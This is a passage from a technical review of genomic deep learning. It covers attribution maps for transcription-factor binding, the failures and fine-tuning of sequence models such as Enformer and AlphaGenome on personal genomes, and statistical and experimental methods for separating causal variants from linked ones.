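| MAX | 88.5% | 26% | 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | 11% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 85.3% | 5% | Near 0 |

For SP1 and TBP, a network can be correct about 85% of the time even though its maps almost never point to the annotated site. A randomly placed window would also usually miss the site, so these maps may be no better than chance. The good result for CTCF is less impressive than it looks because each bound sequence was centred on the strongest signal, so always choosing the middle would probably find many of the sites without a network.

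### Whether the map, the model or the annotation failed

A map can miss a binding site because the attribution method failed to show what the network uses, or because the network doesn't use the site. Researchers could tell these apart with a test that the audit does not include, in which they scramble the letters of the annotated site, keeping its composition the same, and run the network again. If the prediction falls, the network uses the site and the map should have shown it. A faithful map should miss the site if the prediction stays the same.

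*Position* does include a deletion test, which replaced the highest-scoring letters with blanks. For SP1 and TBP, the predictions hardly fell, whichever method scored the letters. *Position* concludes that none of the methods reliably found what the network was using. That may be right, but the predictions could also have held up because the network responds strangely to blanks, which are very different from ordinary DNA.

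The evidence suggests that the failures on SP1 and TBP came mostly from the networks rather than the attribution methods. All five methods failed, including ISM, which directly records how the network responds to a change of letter. ISM could still miss a site, though, if other sites in the sequence made up for its loss. The training data also made composition a useful shortcut, because the researchers matched unbound sequences to bound ones only by chromosome and length. Majdandzic and colleagues made the task harder in their own protein-binding data by using other accessible DNA from the same cells as the unbound examples. In the audit, DNABERT-2 barely learned to predict MAX binding, with an accuracy of only 58.7%, so its maps for that protein are weak evidence about attribution methods. For GATA1, however, the categorical Jacobian did much worse than the other methods on the same network,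 so the choice of method mattered.

The annotations also explain part of the result. Assuming half the sequences in each dataset were bound, about five in six of those bound by CTCF had an annotated CTCF site, compared with only about one in ten for TBP. Even an ideal network would have to recognise most TBP-bound sequences by something other than an annotated site. Across the five proteins, overlap was generally higher where annotated sites were more common, as expected if networks learn to use a site only when it reliably indicates binding.

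*Position* treats the UniBind sites as known causal mechanisms, which is too strong. UniBind identifies sites by combining experiments on where a protein binds with models of the sequence pattern it tends to bind. This is good evidence that the protein binds there, but it doesn't show how much binding would change if someone edited the site, and a second site nearby might compensate. Letters outside the site can also matter. If the Oct4–Sox2 pattern helps Nanog bind, a map that highlighted it would be causally informative but would score zero on a test that accepted only Nanog sites. A causal benchmark would need measurements of binding before and after researchers changed the letters.

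## Sequence models tested on real differences between people

People carry different DNA letters at millions of positions, so researchers can test a sequence model's predicted variant effects against the genomes and gene activity of several hundred people. If those effects are right, the model should correctly predict which people make more of a gene's RNA. Laboratories can also change letters themselves and measure the effect. When researchers tested sequence models on natural differences between people in 2023, the models performed poorly. Attempts to fix the problem have since shown how easily linkage disequilibrium (LD) can influence a model that was previously unaffected by it.

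### Good at ranking genes, poor at comparing people

In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) tested Enformer and three other models on 421 people, most of European ancestry and the rest Yoruba people from Nigeria. They inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence around a gene, ran each model on both chromosome copies and averaged the two predictions. They compared the predictions with RNA measurements from a blood cell line grown from the same person. Each of the 3,259 genes tested had at least one nearby variant associated with its expression, called an expression quantitative trait locus (eQTL).

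The models ranked genes by activity fairly well within each person. Enformer's average rank correlation was 0.55, slightly higher than ExPecto's (0.52) and Basenji2's (0.51), while Xpresso's was only 0.32. Huang and colleagues also calculated a correlation across people for each gene, and these correlations were centred close to zero for all four models. Ordinary linear models, fitted to one gene at a time using the dosages of nearby variants, did much better, so the differences between people were predictable.

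The models responded to the variants, even though the average correlation was near zero. Some genes had strongly positive correlations and others strongly negative ones, where the model predicted more RNA for the people who had less. For the gene *SNHG5*, three of the models had negative correlations and Xpresso had a positive one. The models generally agreed more on the strength of a gene's correlation than on its direction. Genes with strong eQTLs had stronger correlations but were no more likely to have positive ones. Sasse and colleagues reported similar shortcomings in the same issue of *Nature Genetics*.

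### How a wrong direction goes unnoticed

The invented numbers below show how a model can rank genes by expression almost perfectly and still predict the wrong direction of effect for every variant. Each gene has one variant that affects it, and expression is on a logarithmic scale.

| Gene | Measured, no copies | Measured, two copies | Predicted, no copies | Predicted, two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
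| A | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The correlation across genes is above 0.99 among people with no copies of the variants and about 0.98 among people with two, but the correlation across people is −1 for every gene. Differences between genes are so much larger than the variants' effects that getting the direction of those effects wrong hardly changes the ranking of genes. A model trained on one reference genome also has no examples of the second allele, so training doesn't correct the error.

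Such a model can even learn the wrong direction of a variant's effect from accurate data. Suppose a repressor, a protein that turns genes down, binds mostly near very active genes. Genes with its binding site might average 8 on the scale above, and genes without it 5. A network would learn to predict higher expression for genes with the site, which is correct as a comparison between genes. But if a variant destroys the site in one person, the gene's expression rises in that person while the network predicts a fall. This is confounding caused by differences between places in the genome, rather than the usual differences between people.

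If a network wrongly predicts the direction of one variant's effect, that error can reverse the result for a whole gene. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) found in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* that a handful of variants was enough to reproduce a network's accuracy for most of the genes they examined.

Huang and colleagues infer that where the correlation is strongly negative, the model has probably identified the causal variant but predicted the wrong direction for its effect. That is likely in many cases, but LD allows another explanation. Suppose a causal variant z raises expression by 0.3 and a neighbouring variant t lowers it by 0.05 (both effects in standard deviations), and the two variants have a correlation of 0.9. A model that predicts t's effect exactly but no effect for z would still have a correlation of −0.86 with the genetic part of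 the gene's expression. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Enformer was also poor at predicting the direction of individual fine-mapped variants' effects.

### Training on personal genomes

Researchers tried to teach the models what variants do by training them on the genomes and gene activity of many people. Three groups published results in 2026. Drusinsky and colleagues modified Enformer and trained it on blood samples to make Variformer. Rastogi and colleagues gave Enformer the sequences of two people at a time and trained it to predict the difference in their expression, so that only the letters that differed between them could explain it. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, built a smaller network, SAGE-net, and trained it on brain tissue from 689 people. SAGE-net receives the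 reference sequence and both of a person's own copies, and it separately predicts a gene's average expression and how the person's expression differs from that average.

| Model | People in the main dataset | Genes used in training | New people, same genes | New people, new genes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variformer | 670 | 301 | About as accurate as linear models | About the same as Enformer without the extra training |
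| Fine-tuned Enformer | 421 | 400 | Correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.28, matching linear models | No better than before, or slightly worse |
| SAGE-net | 859 | 734 | About as accurate as linear models | No transfer |

For genes in the training set, the extra training largely fixed the direction problem. Drusinsky and colleagues compared the variant effects predicted by Enformer and Variformer with those in elastic nets, linear models that combine the ridge and L1 penalties. Among variants with a substantial weight in the elastic nets, Enformer agreed on the direction for 60.2% and Variformer for 97.4%. However, the elastic nets learned from the same people as Variformer, so the two could share errors. If an elastic net attributed a neighbour's effect to a tag variant, Variformer could agree with it and be wrong about the tag.

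None of the gains extended to genes outside the training set. Training Variformer on about 11,000 genes did not help, and neither did giving it longer sequences. Spiro and colleagues varied SAGE-net's starting weights, error measure, sequence length and network design, but the gains still did not extend to new genes. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* reports that individual-level training also fails on new genes for AlphaGenome and for Evo2, a large model that learns to predict DNA letters from their surroundings.

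### How linkage disequilibrium gets back in

One would expect this pattern of success and failure if the networks had mostly learned which variants predict expression, rather than how DNA controls it. Spiro and colleagues draw this conclusion about SAGE-net.

A sequence model has no separate input for each variant, but it can learn to recognise a variant from the letters around it. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible strings of 20 letters, and the genome is only about three billion letters long, so apart from repeated sequences, the 20 letters around a variant usually occur nowhere else. A network that learns to recognise them, with a C or a T at the variable position, has in effect learned that variant's dosage. It can then add, for example, 0.3 to the prediction for each T, as a linear model would, without any information about what the letters do. This doesn't help it make predictions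 for other genes.

Once the network works this way, it can't use the new data to separate two variants in perfect LD, and neither can a genotype model. Earlier training on the reference genome can lead the network to favour a variant in a recognisable binding site. If neither variant is in a site that the network has learned to recognise, or only the non-causal one is, the new data can't correct it.

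Adding more people doesn't help a model much in learning what a change of letter can do. Data from hundreds of people who carry either a C or a T at one position allow a precise comparison of those two letters, but they are still only one example of a change. On the 1,000 genes that linear models predicted best, SAGE-net's accuracy levelled off at around 400 people. Variants with a frequency below 5% contributed little to its predictions.

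Several other results fit this account. Rastogi and colleagues froze most of Enformer during the new training and lost little accuracy, which suggests that the training mainly changed how the last layers used patterns the network had already learned. SAGE-net's predictions of average expression for new genes got steadily worse as it trained on personal genomes. Training it on more genes also made it less accurate on the original ones, although the extra examples should have helped a network that was learning general rules.

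The most direct evidence that LD affects the network's predictions comes from a test across populations. For 200 genes, Rastogi and colleagues trained on people of European ancestry and tested on Yoruba people. The average correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for 200 other genes where they split people into training and test sets at random. Linear models lost accuracy too. Alleles absent from the training data explained only a small part of the drop, and Rastogi and colleagues attribute most of it to poor identification of causal variants. This is consistent with the network relying partly on tags, which predict less well where LD differs. The fine-tuned network did slightly better than the best linear model on the Yoruba samples, so it may have identified causal variants a little more often.

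If a sequence model was trained on many people's genomes, a common variant can score high on its attribution map because of linkage disequilibrium (LD), even though the model's input is a DNA sequence.

### Evidence that the networks also learn some regulation

The gene *GSTM3* is the best example of a network learning biology from personal genomes. Models trained only on the reference genome predicted the wrong direction for differences in its expression between people, but SAGE-net predicted the right one. Spiro and colleagues used in silico mutagenesis (ISM) to map the sequence around the variant that fine-mapping had picked out as causal. The variant disrupts a pattern in SAGE-net's map that lowers expression and matches the binding site of the protein HLF. The maps from Enformer and SAGE-net's reference-only version did not show this pattern.

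A run of tall letters around the variant would not be convincing by itself, because a network that had merely memorised the surrounding 20 letters could also produce one. Changing any of those letters might stop the network recognising the string. The match to a known binding site is better evidence, but Spiro and colleagues chose this gene as an illustration, and some matches will occur by chance.

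Drusinsky and colleagues looked for such patterns more systematically. The variants that most affected Variformer's predictions disrupted binding sites significantly more often than the variants chosen by elastic nets. One of its top variants for the gene *ZFP57* creates a binding site for NF-κB proteins, which regulate immune genes. Only about one person in 800 carries that variant, so Variformer is unlikely to have memorised its effect by comparing carriers with everyone else. Nobody has shown that the prediction is right.

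Training on personal genomes also improved the ranking of fine-mapped variants. Variformer distinguished them from other variants with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for a ridge regression and 0.61 for Enformer. The fine-mapping used the same collection of blood samples as the training, which favours Variformer and the ridge regression because both were fitted to those samples. Rastogi and colleagues took their fine-mapped variants from a separate study, and their fine-tuned network also did best.

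Results for DNA methylation, a chemical mark that cells attach to DNA, were more encouraging. A network trained on the reference genome predicted average methylation across the genome well (a correlation of 0.82) but again struggled to predict the direction of variant effects. Spiro and colleagues then trained on up to 100,000 regions in 513 people, and this time predictions improved for regions outside the training set. Accuracy on the original training regions fell as the number of regions grew. Both changes make sense if a network with too many variants to memorise has to rely more on general rules.

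The best evidence of transfer comes from He and colleagues, whose network, CLIPNET, predicts where and how strongly cells begin copying DNA into RNA, using only the surrounding 1,000 letters. They trained one version on the genomes of 58 Yoruba people and another on the same measurements paired with the reference genome. The two were about equally accurate across the genome, but the reference version predicted no effect for 17% of 2,057 variants associated with the amount of copying. The researchers then adapted both versions to another cell line and tested them on chromosomes excluded from training, against experiments that measured each allele separately. The version trained on personal genomes still did better, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.038). LD can't explain that result, because the two DNA fragments in each comparison differed only at the variant.

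He and colleagues suggest that local measurements are easier to predict than gene expression because a network predicting expression must learn both what each regulatory region does and how distant regions combine, from only about 20,000 genes. They propose training accurate local models first and combining them afterwards.

### AlphaGenome on personal genomes and eQTLs

Newer models more often predict the direction of expression differences between people correctly, even without training on personal data. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, compared AlphaGenome with Enformer on genomes and RNA from 953 people, using 300 genes in up to 50 tissues. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with expression in 72% of the gene–tissue pairs, compared with 45% for Enformer. For the gene *CUTALP* in lung tissue, the correlation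 was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome. Shen deliberately included genes that linear models could not predict, for which the direction of the correlation may be little better than chance, so 72% probably understates AlphaGenome's performance on genes with clear genetic effects. Linear models and random forests trained on these people's data were still more accurate overall.

Two models with similar accuracy could still give different attribution scores, as in earlier sections. For *ABI3*, AlphaGenome and a random forest predicted expression about equally well (correlations of 0.44–0.46), and ISM ranked the same C-to-T variant highest in both. But the random forest also relied on an A-to-G variant that hardly changed AlphaGenome's predictions, while AlphaGenome responded to two others that did not affect the random forest's predictions. The random forest learned from dosages,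 so its extra variant may be a tag, but this comparison alone can't show whether it is.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* tests AlphaGenome on individual fine-mapped eQTLs. Given one variant that raises expression and one that lowers it, AlphaGenome ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for Borzoi, an earlier model. If researchers keep only predictions large enough to get the direction right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi covers 19%.

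Part of the improvement may come from averaging out noise. The released version of AlphaGenome was trained on randomly mutated sequences to reproduce the combined predictions of many separately trained copies. Leaving out the mutations lowered the score for direction by 0.06, about the size of AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi.

AlphaGenome predicts the size of an effect much less reliably than its direction. Across 17,675 eQTLs, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated effects was 0.50 with signs included and 0.10 without them. A model that got every direction right but assigned sizes at random would still have a signed correlation of about 0.64 if the effects followed a bell curve, so the two figures are compatible. Sizes were easier to predict for effects on DNA accessibility, where the ordinary correlation without signs was 0.45. An AlphaGenome score for expression is therefore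 better evidence of the direction of a variant's effect than of its size. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the fine-mapping, because the reference values are also estimates, made from population data.

### Predictions compared with mutagenesis

Saturation mutagenesis avoids that problem. Researchers make every possible single-letter change in a regulatory region and measure the effect of each one in a reporter assay, which attaches the region to a gene whose output is easy to measure. In one set of these experiments, AlphaGenome's predicted changes in accessibility in matching cell types correlated with the measured effects at 0.57. A regression that combined several of its outputs across all cell types reached 0.65.

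*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) instead used AlphaGenome's predictions of expression for 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory regions. For each region, it divided the spread of the predicted effects by the spread of the measured effects. The table shows the results by distance from the start of the gene.

| Distance from the gene's start | Regions | Median ratio of predicted to measured spread | Median rank correlation of predicted and measured effects |
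| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.26 | 0.41 |
| Nearly 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The predictions for distant regions barely varied. At an enhancer (a region that boosts a gene from a distance) 123,000 letters from the gene *SORT1*, the predicted spread was 3% of the measured one. Raw scores from different regions are therefore not comparable, so a single cutoff for the whole genome makes little sense. When the study pooled all the variants and ranked them by raw score to pick out those with a measurable effect, the area under the curve was only 0.56.

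The study concludes that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within a region. That is fair for some regions near genes, but the correlations are poor at the five most distant regions (0.02 to 0.19). The study also puts a lot of weight on a well-known cancer mutation in the *TERT* promoter, which had the largest measured effect of 777 variants but only the 14th largest predicted effect. That rank is still in the top 2%, which would be good enough for most shortlists.

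Reporter assays are also a flawed test of how well a model handles distance, because the assay takes an enhancer from 123,000 letters away and puts it next to the reporter gene. AlphaGenome predicts the enhancer's effect on the real gene at the real distance, and that effect could well be smaller. The study also took the largest prediction across about 400 cell types and tissues instead of matching the cell type. Both choices probably make AlphaGenome look worse than it is. Still, AlphaGenome does have a weakness at long range. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that the model underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers in experiments that switched them off in their natural positions.

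*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, separates a mutation's average effect from how that effect varies. It uses other researchers' measurements of mutations in 128 regulatory regions, made in a liver cancer cell line and a leukaemia cell line. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.532 for the average effect across the two lines and 0.398 for the difference between them. Diseases usually involve particular cell types, so the lower figure may matter more for explaining them.

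Predictions were even weaker for how one variant changes another's effect. For 68,026 mutations, each tested on two versions of the surrounding DNA that differed by a single letter, the change in effect that AlphaGenome predicted had a correlation of 0.260 with the measured change. Measurements of this change in the two cell lines had a correlation of only 0.421, so these interactions are also hard to measure. A model can predict the combined effect of two mutations fairly well without capturing their interaction. If the mutations lower expression by 0.4 and 0.3 separately and by 0.5 together, the interaction is +0.2, but simply adding the separate effects gives −0.7, which is still in the right direction. Bjerregaard and colleagues found that removing the predicted interactions lowered AlphaGenome's overall correlation only from 0.528 to 0.521.

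*Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* gives an example of why this matters. A protein model predicts that one mutation in the gene *VHL*, which the clinical database ClinVar lists as causing disease, is harmless on the reference background but very damaging on one African haplotype. The figure of 0.260 doesn't apply directly to that study, which used different models and mostly different kinds of variant. Even so, such predictions need laboratory confirmation before anyone uses them to reinterpret a patient's variant.

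Splicing, in which the cell cuts sections out of RNA and joins up the rest, is easier to predict. Across 590,104 mutations in 466 genes, AlphaGenome's own outputs had an average correlation of 0.621 with the measured effects, and SpliceAI, an older specialist model, reached 0.674. The correlation between repeat measurements was 0.809. A model can predict which letters usually occur but still fail to predict their effects. Evo2 correctly predicted 55% of hidden letters in the reporter sequences, but its scores for variants had a correlation of only 0.045 with the measured effects.

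These results are for the first version of AlphaGenome. Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues announced a successor in *AlphaGenome 2* (November 2026). It draws on single-cell biology to predict how variants affect different types of human cell, so the figures for differences between cell types may soon be out of date.

### From expression to disease

Even a perfect prediction of a variant's effect on expression leaves a step to go. If a variant acts on a disease through one gene, then for small changes

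effect on risk ≈ effect on expression in the relevant cells × effect of that expression on risk

A sequence model estimates only the first factor. The second is zero for a gene that plays no part in the disease, and negative when an allele that raises expression lowers the risk. A variant that affects several genes, or one gene in several tissues, has a separate product for each.

Researchers have applied AlphaGenome to 18,537 GWAS signals, each with a set of variants that probably includes the causal one. At a cutoff that gave 80% accuracy on the direction of eQTLs, the model made a confident prediction for at least one variant in 49% of the sets. That figure counts predictions for variants that may not be causal. When the researchers weighted each prediction by the variant's probability of being causal, the figure fell to 11%. The model predicts whether an allele raises or lowers a gene's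 expression, not whether that gene affects the disease.

Large predicted effects are more common among variants that probably affect traits than among similar variants that don't, but a strict cutoff misses most of the trait variants, especially those from GWAS. Some of the missed variants may act in cell types or developmental stages absent from the training data. Population studies of expression also miss many trait variants. Drusinsky and colleagues note that the eQTLs found by linear models often don't coincide with trait-associated variants, and *Fine-tuning sequence to function deep learning models on large-scale proteomic data* adds that many GWAS signals match no variant known to affect a molecular measurement.

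Linking a variant's predicted effect to a rare disease is easiest when earlier research has already identified the gene involved. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a search for the causes of unsolved cases, in which researchers at the Broad Institute and their colleagues ranked variants by a score based on AlphaGenome's predictions. They found an overlooked variant in *DNM1*, a gene that earlier studies of patients had strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which would disrupt the gene's RNA.

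## Evidence that can separate a causal variant from its neighbours

In a region of strong linkage disequilibrium (LD), a GWAS and a genotype model's map usually leave several candidate variants. A sequence model can rank one above the others, but it predicts only molecular effects. Researchers have better tools for narrowing the list, from statistics on the same genotypes to editing DNA in living cells. Each rules out some explanations for an association but not others, and attribution scores can contribute to several of these methods.

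### Fine-mapping

Fine-mapping estimates the probability that each variant in an associated region is causal. A widely used method, SuSiE (short for "sum of single effects"), fits all the variants in the region together. *Integration of expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* writes the model as

trait = X·b + noise, where b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K

X holds everyone's dosages. Each b_k is a list of effects with exactly one non-zero entry, so it stands for one causal variant. The probability that a given effect belongs to variant v is

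α(v) = π(v) × BF(v) / (sum of π × BF over all the variants)

where π(v) is the prior probability that v is the causal variant, and the Bayes factor BF(v) measures how much better the data fit with an effect at v than without one. The software estimates one effect while holding the others at their current values, moves on to the next, and cycles until the estimates settle. A variant's posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is the probability that at least one of the K effects belongs to it.

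Fitting the variants' effects together can correct a mistake that a GWAS cannot. In Wang and Huang's simulation, SuSiE might at first choose the harmless variant with the smallest p-value, but once the model includes effects at both causal variants, the harmless one explains no further variation in the trait.

SuSiE also reports credible sets. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* describes the usual method, which ranks the variants by their probability of being causal for one effect and adds them to the set, highest first, until their total probability passes 95%. If the model's assumptions hold, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the causal variant. Researchers often discard a set if any two of its variants have a correlation below 0.5, because such a set doesn't represent a clear signal.

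If two linked variants have equal prior probabilities of being causal, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is roughly exp((s₁² − s₂²)/2), where s is a variant's estimated effect divided by its standard error. The table shows this ratio for a causal variant with an effect of 0.02 and one neighbour, assuming that s₁ and s₂ take their expected values.

| Correlation | People | PIP, causal variant | PIP, neighbour |
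| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Any number | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A PIP of 0.60 is an honest answer where an L1 penalty or clumping would have kept one variant and dropped the other.

Fine-mapping accounts for LD among the variants in the data, but any confounding by ancestry or family in the association data carries over into its results. It also assumes that the causal variant is in the data. In the earlier example, two tags shared the effect of a missing causal variant. Neither tag can explain the association alone, so if the region's data contain only these two variants, a large enough sample will push both PIPs towards 1, even though neither variant causes the disease.

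### Attribution scores as prior weights

Fine-mapping software usually gives every variant the same prior. Three variants in perfect LD then get a PIP of 1/3 each, whatever the sample size. A sequence model can break the tie, because it has information about the DNA around each variant that the association data lack. Suppose this evidence makes the first variant four times as likely to be causal as either of the others. The update is

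new PIP = weight × old PIP / (sum of weight × old PIP)

and with weights of 4, 1 and 1 it gives about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The association data contributed nothing to this change, so the new PIPs are only as good as the weights. Where LD is imperfect, the data can overrule the model. If they favoured the second variant over the others by 20 to 1, the same weights would give 0.16, 0.80 and 0.04.

Wang, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging supervised learning for functionally informed fine-mapping of cis-eQTLs*, applied this formula to gene expression in GTEx, a large collection of human tissue samples. Near the gene *CITED4*, four variants in perfect LD had a PIP of 0.25 each. One of them creates a binding site for SPI1, a protein involved in the development of some white blood cells. Its weight was more than 25 times that of any of the other three, which raised its PIP to 0.956.

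Those weights came from a random forest that combined 5,313 scores from the sequence model Basenji with other information about each variant. In whole blood, the Basenji scores accounted for 55% of the forest's feature importance and distance from the start of the gene for 43%. The forest was trained on variants that fine-mapping had already classified with confidence, with PIPs above 0.9 or below 0.0001.

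A model's scores can be used this way only if they are independent of the association data, and scores from a genotype model trained on the same people are not. Suppose the data favour a causal variant over its neighbour by 1.5 to 1, which gives PIPs of 0.60 and 0.40. A genotype model trained on those people might well divide its credit in the same ratio. Using that credit as weights turns 1.5 to 1 into 2.25 to 1, and the PIPs become 0.69 and 0.31 without any new data. Repeating the step with another such model would give 0.77 and 0.23. In perfect LD, random starting weights can leave all the credit on one variant, and its PIP would then jump from 0.5 to 1 because of the seed. A sequence model fine-tuned on the same people's genomes carries the same risk.

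The random forest is an intermediate case because its labels came from the same GTEx data that it later helped to fine-map. This overlap probably did little harm at *CITED4*, because the four variants' PIP of 0.25 falls between the two cutoffs, so they supplied no labels for that gene.

The weights also need calibration, because a predicted effect four times as large does not make a variant four times as likely to be causal. Wang and colleagues binned variants by the forest's raw score and set each bin's probability to the fraction of its labelled variants that were causal. Suppose a sequence model gives three variants scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If 2% of labelled variants scoring around 0.8 are causal, and 1% of those scoring around 0.2, the weights should be 2, 1 and 1, which gives PIPs of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The bins should also account for distance, because AlphaGenome's predictions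 of expression are far too small for distant regions.

Overconfident weights can produce many false discoveries. In whole blood, the weights added 1,125 variant–gene pairs with a PIP above 0.9. Limiting the largest weight to 100 times the smallest reduced this number to 269. At *CITED4*, replacing each weight with its square root, a rough way to rely less on the model, would lower the top PIP from 0.956 to 0.75.

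How much sequence models add is still uncertain. Kathail and colleagues describe a test in which five copies of the model Basenji2 gave inconsistent directions of effect for more than half of fine-mapped eQTLs. Averaging several copies is therefore sensible. In another study they cite, scores from Basenji and an older model, DeepSEA, added little information about trait heritability beyond conventional annotations such as conservation between species. Researchers can at least show what the weights contributed by running the analysis with and without them, as *Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants* did with SuSiE and splicing scores.

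### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial variant that serves as a negative control for a real one. Unlike the shuffled decoys in Reynolds and Pan's benchmark, knockoffs preserve LD. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) requires that exchanging any set of variants for their knockoffs leave the joint distribution of the genotypes unchanged, and that the knockoffs carry no information about the trait beyond what the real genotypes contain. A harmless neighbour and its knockoff are therefore equally correlated with the causal variant, and equally likely to receive attribution because of that correlation.

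The procedure works with almost any model:

1. Generate a knockoff of every variant without using the trait.
2. Train the model on the real variants and the knockoffs together.
3. For each variant, calculate W, its importance minus its knockoff's importance.
4. Select the variants with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q.

Here q is the false discovery rate the researchers will accept, meaning the expected share of false findings among the selected variants. A harmless variant is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative values of W is roughly the number of large positive ones that are false. If 30 variants are above t and 2 are below −t, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%.

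An attribution score can serve as the importance in step 3, but it may not work well. Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of 1,000 inputs, 30 of which affected the outcome linearly. DeepLIFT scores combined with knockoffs found 12% of the true signals. Their own network, DeepPINK, found 97% by connecting each input and its knockoff to a shared filter in the first layer, where the two compete for weight. Both methods kept false discoveries well below the 20% target in that setting. However, adjacent inputs in the simulation had a correlation of only about −0.4 and all other pairs were uncorrelated, so the problem was much easier than separating variants in LD. A more recent paper on these methods, *GRIP2* (2026), also measures how much the selected set of inputs changes between runs that differ only in noise and starting weights.

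Strong LD weakens the knockoff method because it makes each knockoff more like the variant it is the control for. If two variants have a correlation of r and the method treats them alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 2r − 1 with its original. This minimum is 0.8 for r = 0.9 and 0.98 for r = 0.99. In perfect LD, each knockoff is identical to its original, and the method can't select either variant.

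KnockoffZoom, described by Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*, divides the genome into blocks of linked SNPs at several levels of detail and tests whether each block carries information about the trait that the other blocks lack. It can trace a strong signal to a very small block, but a weak one only to a large block. Sesia and colleagues tested the method on simulated traits, using real genotypes at 591,000 SNPs from 350,000 British people. As the genetic effects got stronger, KnockoffZoom's findings covered narrower regions, while those of a standard GWAS program covered wider ones because more neighbouring SNPs passed its threshold.

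Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, but the variants they select aren't necessarily causal. A variant counts as a false discovery only if it is independent of the trait given all the other variants. A tag of an unmeasured causal variant is not independent, so selecting it counts as correct. Selecting the ancestry marker in the earlier suppressor example would also count as correct, even though it helped the model only by correcting a tag. Sesia and colleagues add that imputing the missing variants can't fix this, since the imputed values are calculated from the measured SNPs and contain no further information about the trait. Conditioning on the rest of the genome removes much of the confounding by ancestry, but it can't remove a confounder that the genotypes don't capture.

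### Parents and children

In *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies*, Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020) rely on the same chance inheritance of alleles as sibling comparisons. Their Digital Twin Test compares each child with "twins", synthetic children of the same parents simulated using an established mathematical model of how chromosomes recombine. To test one region, the simulation keeps the real child's DNA outside that region and randomly redraws the DNA within it from the parents' DNA.

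The researchers then measure how well the real children's genotypes account for the trait, and do the same with each set of twins. If the region contains no causal variant, the real children are one more random draw. If the genotypes of 4 out of 999 sets of twins account for the trait at least as well as the real children's, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

The twins have the same parents as the real child, so ancestry, the family home and assortative mating cannot produce a false signal. Any predictive model can supply the measure of fit, including a neural network trained on other people. A network that relies on ancestry markers would make the test less sensitive, but the test would still be valid because those markers don't improve predictions for the real children any more than for the twins. This test is probably the safest way to use a genotype model to search for causes.

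The test has poor resolution because recombination separates two variants 10,000 letters apart in only about one transmission in 10,000. Even 10,000 families, with 20,000 transmissions, would provide about two cases in which a child inherited one variant's allele without the other's. The test can therefore show that a region affects the trait, but rarely which variant does. It also assumes accurate genotypes, and selection into the study could still distort the result. If an allele makes children more likely to take part, participants will have inherited it more than half the time.

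### Reporter assays and genome editing

Experiments can test a variant separately from its neighbours by changing a single DNA letter. For example, a reporter assay can compare two DNA fragments that differ only at that variant, in the same type of cell. If their output differs reliably, LD, ancestry and family cannot be the reason. Laboratories can test thousands of variants at once.

The result applies to that fragment in that cell type. The fragment usually sits outside the chromosome, without its normal packaging and close to a gene it does not normally control. A variant might have an effect in the assay but none in the genome, where the surrounding DNA may be closed. It might also have no effect in the assay because it works only with a distant enhancer or in another cell type.

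Genome editing tests DNA in its natural context. Tools based on CRISPR, a system that guides a protein to a chosen DNA sequence, provide several kinds of evidence. Silencing an enhancer shows whether it affects a gene, but not which of the many variants inside it is responsible. Cutting the DNA at a variant usually deletes or inserts a few letters, which shows whether the sequence there matters. Only an exact swap of one allele for the other tests the variant itself. Kathail and colleagues note that the throughput of CRISPR experiments is still limited, so researchers have to choose their candidates carefully, and attribution maps can help them choose.

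Experiments can also supply the link between an enhancer and its gene that an attribution map lacks. Kathail and colleagues describe work by Martyn and colleagues, who edited a promoter and a distant enhancer of the gene *PPIF* five letters at a time. For the enhancer edits, models predicted the change at the gene itself very poorly but predicted activity at the enhancer moderately well. The best predictions of expression took the model's score at the enhancer, which gave the relative importance of the letters, and multiplied it by the measured effect of the whole enhancer on the gene.

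### Colocalisation

A variant associated with a disease may lie close to one associated with a gene's expression. The two signals could come from a single causal variant, or from two different variants in LD, and colocalisation methods estimate which is more likely. Wang and colleagues used a simple measure:

colocalisation probability = PIP for expression × PIP for the trait

They calculated it for each variant and tissue, took the highest value for each gene, and considered a gene a candidate if that value was above 0.1.

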